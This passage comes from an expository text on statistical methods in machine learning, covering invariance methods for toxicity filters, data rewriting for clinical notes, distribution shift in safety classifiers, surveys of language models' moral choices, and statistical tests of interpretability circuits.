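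Comments seldom come with useful environments attached, so the paper introduces a way to build them, called EVIAN (Environments via Negativa). It has three steps:

1. Corrupt each text to destroy its real relation to toxicity while keeping spurious cues. One version scrambles the word order. Another discards the text and keeps only metadata, such as labels for which social groups the comment mentions.
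2. Train a simple model to predict toxicity from the corrupted data. Whatever it learns should be spurious.
3. Group the original texts by that model's predictions, and treat each group as an environment.

Texts in the same group should have similar levels of the spurious cue, so a classifier that has to work equally well in every group should gain little from using it. This depends on the corruption removing the real signal. Scrambling a sentence probably leaves some of that signal in place, because a slur is still recognizable when the words are out of order.

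#### Results on constructed shifts and GPT-3 text

The first tests used online news comments to which Zheng and colleagues had added spurious cues. In one test, they gave each comment a marker that matched its toxicity label 90% of the time in one training environment and 99% in another. V-REx performed better than ordinary training when this correlation weakened or reversed.

In the other experiment, the researchers used GPT-3 to add grammatical mistakes to toxic comments in the training data and to non-toxic comments in the test data. Ordinary training reached an accuracy of 0.06. V-REx, with environments based on the number of grammatical errors, reached 0.16 at its strongest setting. Random guessing would give 0.50, so the improved classifier must still have relied heavily on grammar. This was also an easy case for invariance methods, because the researchers knew which cue was misleading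 and could define the environments by it.

The harder tests used text that GPT-3 generated from prompts, with toxicity labels from human annotators. One set of prompts came from web text, and the other asked for provocative statements by people in various professions. When Zheng and colleagues chose β using a held-out part of the training data, no invariance method improved significantly on ordinary training, whether the environments were formed with EVIAN or in other ways.

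They then chose β using labelled samples from the same GPT-3 text that the filter would have to classify. On the professions dataset, V-REx with the metadata version of EVIAN reduced the loss from 1.02 to 0.69. There was still no significant gain on the other dataset, and the scrambling version of EVIAN did not help on either dataset.

Even the successful result is modest. Its loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct label, was 0.69, the same as that of a classifier that rated every text as 50% likely to be toxic. Ordinary training led to a higher loss because the resulting classifier often gave a high probability to the wrong label. Developers with labelled samples of the new text could also add them to the training data, but the main comparison doesn't include this option.

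### Rewriting the data

In the same year, Feder and colleagues tried to remove the spurious correlation from the data itself. Hospitals often send patients with certain conditions to particular caregivers, so a model that predicts diagnoses from clinical notes may learn to recognize a caregiver's writing style. Their method, CATO, estimates what other caregivers would have written about the same patient and adds those versions to the training data with the diagnosis unchanged. In causal terms, the caregiver is the treatment and the note is the outcome.

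One version of CATO asks a language model to rewrite a note in another caregiver's style, using that caregiver's notes on similar patients as examples. The version that produced the main clinical results works on numerical representations of notes. It starts with an earlier note on the patient, finds a similar patient whose final note the other caregiver wrote, and adds the change between that second patient's earlier and final notes. Economists call this difference-in-differences. Both versions assume that the records include everything that influences both the choice of caregiver and the content of the note, so hidden confounders remain a problem.

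Feder and colleagues trained models on notes from one large medical dataset and tested them on notes from other hospitals. For predicting clinical conditions, CATO raised precision (the share of predicted conditions that were correct) by more than 7 percentage points and recall (the share of actual conditions that the model found) by more than 8. IRM and the other invariance methods also beat ordinary training, but by less. In a test on restaurant reviews with a built-in spurious cue, the language-model version raised accuracy from 0.64 to 0.75. Adding generated reviews without causal guidance lowered it from 0.64 to 0.62. CATO needs more prior knowledge than EVIAN because someone has to identify and record the spurious attribute.

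### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Later comparisons give little support to IRM as a general replacement for ordinary training. According to *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025), Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, two of the four researchers who introduced IRM, found in 2021 that no method beat well-tuned ordinary training by more than 1% on their DomainBed image benchmarks. A 2025 study found that an even better-tuned version beat all the recent methods. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* identifies an exception, showing that pooling the data is provably suboptimal when the same input calls for different predictions in different environments, but the remedy is to give the model the environment as an input.

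Some newer methods do better. In *Domain Generalization via Pareto Optimal Gradient Matching* (2025), IRM and V-REx did poorly on real images, while methods that align the direction of learning across environments beat ordinary training. These results used validation data from the test environment, the same advantage that the toxicity filter needed. *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) introduces a method using a small amount of unlabelled data from the new environment. It raised accuracy over ordinary training by 38.9 percentage points on one benchmark with strong spurious correlations and by 49.5 on another, while some competing methods did worse than ordinary training. Both papers suggest that even a sample of data from the environment where a model will be used helps a lot. Most of this evidence concerns images. *Invariant Gradient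 Alignment for Robust Reasoning Distillation* (2026) adapts invariance to training language models to reason, and notes that earlier methods were mainly for classifying images or tables.

The problem that Zheng and colleagues described persists. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) studied small classifiers that use a language model's internal activity to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and concluded that distribution shift "remains a difficult problem" for these classifiers and for those built from language models. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) reports that OpenAI's moderation tool scored 61.4 on one set of prompts, 37.8 on another and 12.1 on a third. Different definitions of unsafe text may explain some of that spread, but LlamaGuard3-8B, a larger open classifier, scored about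 77 on both of the sets where OpenAI's tool did worst.

Evaluation methods can hide a classifier's reliance on shortcuts. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) combined 18 datasets of malicious and harmless prompts and tested classifiers on whole datasets held out of training. Eleven of the datasets contain only one kind of prompt, so if researchers split the pooled data at random, a classifier could score well just by recognizing which dataset a prompt came from. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports a safety classifier that relies less on such shortcuts, but cautions that good results on the tested benchmarks do not guarantee robustness to every shift in the data or to attackers who adapt.

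## Statistical tests of language models' moral choices and circuits

A language model's answer to a moral question can depend on the question's wording, much as a toxicity filter can respond to grammar instead of toxicity. In *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023) treated this as a measurement problem. They first defined the quantity they wanted to estimate (the estimand), then surveyed 28 models.

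### The MoralChoice survey

Each scenario in the survey has a short context and two possible actions. In 687 clear scenarios, most human annotators judged one action better, such as waiting for a pedestrian instead of hitting them. In 680 ambiguous ones, neither action is clearly right. In one of these, a terminally ill mother in constant pain asks her child to help her die. GPT-4 drafted the clear scenarios, and an older OpenAI model expanded 100 handwritten dilemmas into the ambiguous set. Both models were also among those tested.

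A language model produces text, and many different sentences can express the same choice. Scherrer and colleagues therefore add up the probabilities of all the answers that amount to choosing an action. Their main estimand averages this total over wordings:

P(action) = sum over wordings z of p(z) · P(action | wording z)

Each scenario has six wordings, made from three templates that each list the two actions in both orders. The model answers A or B in one template, repeats the action it prefers in another, and compares the two actions in the third. The analyst chose to weight all six wordings equally, since nobody knows how often real users phrase a question in each way, and other weights could give different results. Each model answered every wording of an ambiguous scenario ten times, for a total of 60 answers per scenario.

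The average can hide very different behaviour. Suppose model A always picks whichever action comes first in the question. It then picks action 1 in three wordings and action 2 in the other three. Model B is split 50/50 in every wording. Two further measures tell them apart:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average probability of action 1 | 50% | 50% |
| Average entropy | 0 | 1 |
| Question-form consistency | 0 | 1 |

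Entropy measures uncertainty, from 0 bits for a certain choice to 1 bit for an even split between two actions. Average entropy is the mean over the six wordings. Question-form consistency is 1 minus the average divergence between the model's choices in each wording and its overall average. Model A is at 0% or 100% in every wording, a divergence of one bit from its average of 50%, so its consistency is 0 and it is inconsistent rather than uncertain like model B.

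The entropy of the averaged choice equals the average entropy plus 1 minus the consistency, so an analyst can see how much of a model's apparent indecision comes from the wording.

In the clear scenarios, most models usually picked the commonsense action, though at least seven of the 28 strongly favoured taking a shortcut in a marathon. The main exceptions were the smallest models. Three small OpenAI models answered each wording of a question confidently, but their answers changed with the template and the order of the options. Small models from Google and BigScience were consistent but unsure.

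### Did preference training cause the agreement?

Most models had no clear preference in the ambiguous scenarios. Seven did, six of them commercial, and their choices split about 80/20 on average. Scherrer and colleagues then correlated the choices of the models that were both consistent and certain. GPT-4, two versions of Claude and Google's PaLM 2 agreed closely, with a correlation of at least 0.75 for every pair. None of the four had a correlation above 0.28 with any model in the cluster that contained the open-source models. All four strongly preferred refusing to help the mother die.

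Scherrer and colleagues hypothesize that preference training caused this. Developers had trained many of the commercial models on people's judgements of the models' answers, and the resulting preferences may have carried over to ambiguous cases. The open models had only learned to follow instructions on academic tasks.

This comparison is itself confounded. No open model in the survey had more than about 7 billion parameters, while the four that agreed were probably much larger, though their developers had not disclosed their sizes. Size may affect how decisive a model is, and the companies that could afford large models were also the ones doing preference training. Whether a model is open or closed is correlated with both size and preference training, and closed models may have had other undisclosed training or filtering. The survey includes no large model known to lack preference training,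 so it lacks the overlap needed to adjust for size.

Flan-t5-xl, an open model without preference training, also had clear preferences, and Google had not disclosed whether its version of PaLM 2 received such training. But two commercial models from AI21 Labs, one with an estimated 100 billion parameters or more, grouped with the open models, so size and commercial access were not enough to produce the agreement.

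A better test compares the same model before and after training. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) did this with open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, tracking their stances on topics such as immigration and abortion. Most of the change came from supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. Fine-tuning one model on real conversations with GPT-3.5 raised its share of neutral answers on immigration by 38 percentage points, mostly in the first tenth of training.

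Preference training came afterwards and usually changed the models' stances less, because the preferred and rejected answers in standard datasets express nearly the same values. However, one algorithm raised supportive answers on climate change by 27 points. Training also reshaped the models' stances when the researchers built preference data whose answers clearly differed in values. These results count against preference training as the default explanation for agreement among commercial models, which could also have come from imitating similar examples. But Bhatia and colleagues studied political stances in small models, so their evidence about GPT-4's moral choices is indirect.

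### The survey on newer models

In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) tested 22 models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 302 of the ambiguous scenarios, lightly edited, using the same six wordings. Newer models were generally more decisive than those of 2023, and 19 of the 22 leaned towards the action that follows the moral rule. The choice of scenarios may explain part of this, because Sauter and Schirmer kept only those in which exactly one action breaks the rule, and these may be easier to decide.

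Their data also help to separate size from access. The table shows how often a model was close to evenly split, with a probability between 40% and 60%:

| Models | Scenarios near an even split |
|---|---|
| Closed | 5.8% |
| Open, under 10 billion parameters | 17.0% |
| Open, 10 to 100 billion | 5.6% |
| Open, over 100 billion | 6.5% |

Large open models were about as decisive as closed ones, so most of the gap between open and closed models in this sample is associated with size. Most of the small open models had also received preference or reinforcement training, which evidently did not make them as decisive as the large ones. However, the two groups of larger models have only two members each, and Sauter and Schirmer caution that their correlations cannot isolate causes.

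The details of a scenario also affected the answers. Spelling out the benefits of breaking a rule, describing the victims' suffering or making the victim a relative typically made rule-breaking 5 to 15 points more likely. People may reasonably think such details matter. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) placed an unrelated story before the question, and the shifts this produced are harder to defend. In clear scenarios, unpleasant stories, such as one about a foul smell, lowered Llama-3.2-3B's probability of following the moral rule by more than 30 points. Most of this drop came from adding any story, since neutral and pleasant ones also lowered the probability. GPT-4.1 showed no significant drop in ambiguous scenarios.

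Averaging over six wordings does not cover this kind of variation or changes in the type of question. *From Stability to Inconsistency* (2025) reports similar moral profiles across GPT, Claude, Llama and Gemini models, but their answers varied depending on whether the question offered one option to agree with or several to choose from.

Training a model to be more consistent may not improve its judgement. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, trained a small Gemma 4 model to write better moral arguments, with the model itself as judge. Reversing the order of the options changed its verdict in 14.3% of ambiguous MoralChoice comparisons before training and 6.6% afterwards. Its tendency to side with whoever was telling the story barely changed, and its accuracy at identifying the morals of fables fell from 56.5% to 53.4%. Question-form consistency is therefore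 useful for finding unreliable answers, but a high score does not mean the answers are good.

### Circuits and interventions

Unlike the survey, which measures a model from outside, Shi and colleagues' 2024 paper tests claims about what happens inside it. They start from the circuit hypothesis, which holds that a language model carries out each of its capabilities mainly through a small subnetwork. They describe the model as a graph whose nodes are its attention heads (which move information between words) and its other processing layers. An edge means that one node's output feeds into another, and a circuit is a set of edges that connects the input to the output.

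To run a circuit alone, a researcher has to decide what its nodes should receive along edges outside the circuit. One method is activation patching. Take the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19", which a model should complete with a number above 73. The researcher first runs the model with 1901 in place of 1973 and saves the activations, which are the numbers each node outputs. The researcher then runs the original prompt, but feeds in the saved activations along every edge outside the circuit. If the output still favours years after 73, the circuit has carried the necessary information.

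Because the researcher sets the values, this is an intervention in the same sense as "do" in the drug example. The researcher can also run the same prompt with and without the change, so there are no confounders to adjust for. The result does depend on which values replace the missing inputs, and setting them to zero can give a different result.

### Three strict tests

Shi and colleagues examined six circuits from earlier research. Two are synthetic circuits in networks that a compiler built from known programs. Two more, induction (repeating an earlier sequence) and docstring (completing variable names in code comments), come from very small networks. The last two, from GPT-2 small, are greater-than, which handles the years described above, and indirect object identification, which completes "John gave an apple to" with the right name.

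The null hypothesis, or default claim, in each of these three tests is that the circuit has the ideal property. A test rejects this claim when the data would be very unlikely if the claim were true.

- **Equivalence.** The circuit and the full model should each do better about half the time. The null is that the circuit's chance of beating the model on a random input is between 40% and 60%. The test ignores the size of the difference, so a circuit that does very slightly worse on every input fails.
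- **Independence.** With the circuit knocked out, the rest of the network should have no information about the task. The null is that its scores are statistically independent of the full model's. The test measures the dependence between the two sets of scores, then shuffles one set many times to see how much dependence arises by chance.
- **Minimality.** Every edge should matter. The researchers remove an edge and measure the average change in score. They compare this with removing an edge from a random path that they have added to the circuit, on the assumption that the added path is useless. The null is that the real edge matters more than 90% of the random ones.

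| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic (both) | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Indirect object | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

In the results table, a tick means that a circuit passed the test, as the text and p-values show. The original caption instead defines a tick as a rejected null, which would make every pass a failure. Shi and colleagues kept this wording in the published version. Induction, for example, has a tick for independence but a p-value of 0.669, far too high to reject the null. Docstring's pass on minimality is also doubtful. In an appendix, Shi and colleagues omit the circuit from their list of minimal circuits and report that fewer than half of its edges differ significantly from the random ones.

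The four circuits that researchers had found in trained networks clearly failed the equivalence test, beating the full model on between 3% and 24% of inputs. Many edges were also unnecessary, since removing about 50% of the greater-than circuit's edges, or about 20% of the indirect-object circuit's, barely changed how closely each matched the model.

The passes are weaker evidence because a test with too little data can have low power, meaning a low chance of rejecting a false null. Suppose a circuit beats the model on only 20% of inputs. With ten inputs, the equivalence test rejects the null only if the circuit wins at most once or at least nine times, so this circuit would wrongly pass 62% of the time. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study this kind of error for the equivalence and independence tests.

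The Induction circuit passed the independence test with a measured dependence of 0.001, the same to three decimal places as the Docstring and indirect-object circuits, which both failed. The figures are not strictly comparable across tasks, but the Induction dataset has only 40 sequences of text, and a larger one might have changed the result.

### Comparisons with random circuits

Two more flexible tests start from the null hypothesis that the circuit is not clearly better than random circuits. Passing means rejecting that hypothesis, so a pass is stronger evidence for the circuit.

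A circuit passes the sufficiency test if it matches the model's behaviour more closely than at least 90% of random circuits. Four circuits that fall short of the ideal still passed this test. The greater-than and indirect-object circuits passed even against random circuits with 90% as many edges as the whole model, while the Induction and Docstring circuits passed against random circuits with 30% as many.

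The partial necessity test checks whether knocking out a circuit does more damage than knocking out a random circuit of the same size. All four circuits passed when the random circuits came from the rest of the network, but Docstring failed when they could include edges from the circuit being tested.

Oddly, for both GPT-2 circuits, knocking out the entire model did less damage than knocking out the circuit alone when the replacement activations came from an altered prompt, but not when they were zero. Replacing every activation gives the model's normal output for the altered prompt, whereas replacing only the circuit's activations mixes activations from two prompts. Shi and colleagues conclude that knockout results alone cannot establish a circuit's quality.

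### Would another dataset give the same circuit?

All five tests take a circuit as given. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) point out this limit in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* and ask how much the circuit itself would change with different data. They resampled the examples for three tasks 100 times and searched for a circuit each time, in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. On average, two circuits shared 56% of the edges found in at least one of them, so two circuits of 100 edges each would have about 72 in common. The overlap was about 80% with newly generated datasets or paraphrased prompts.

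The search settings mattered even more in some cases. On the greater-than task in the instruction-trained Llama model, one change of settings produced a circuit that overlapped less than 9% with the typical one. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest that researchers call a circuit stable only if the average overlap under resampling is above 80%.

Such instability may be only an estimation problem, but it could also be a sign of non-identifiability, meaning that several different circuits explain the behaviour equally well. Méloux and colleagues say that their results are consistent with non-identifiability but do not prove it. The removable edges in the greater-than circuit also suggest non-identifiability, since the circuit matches the model about equally well with or without them. Preferring the smaller circuit would resolve that case, but it would not help in choosing between two different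 circuits of the same size.

Some of the instability seems avoidable. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) introduces a search method whose circuits are more similar across samples than those from a standard method, and match the model's behaviour about as well. The experiments covered models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. *Certified Circuits* (2026) seeks formal guarantees that a circuit will stay the same when the examples change.

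Better search may still not lead to one circuit per task. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* also reports that different prompt templates for the same task activate distinct circuits, so its experiments treat each template separately. A circuit found from a mixture of templates would depend on the mixture, much as the MoralChoice average depends on the weights given to the six wordings. In *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, Sun (2025) treats such variation as information about the model and proposes assessing a model's performance by measuring how consistently it applies the same circuit.
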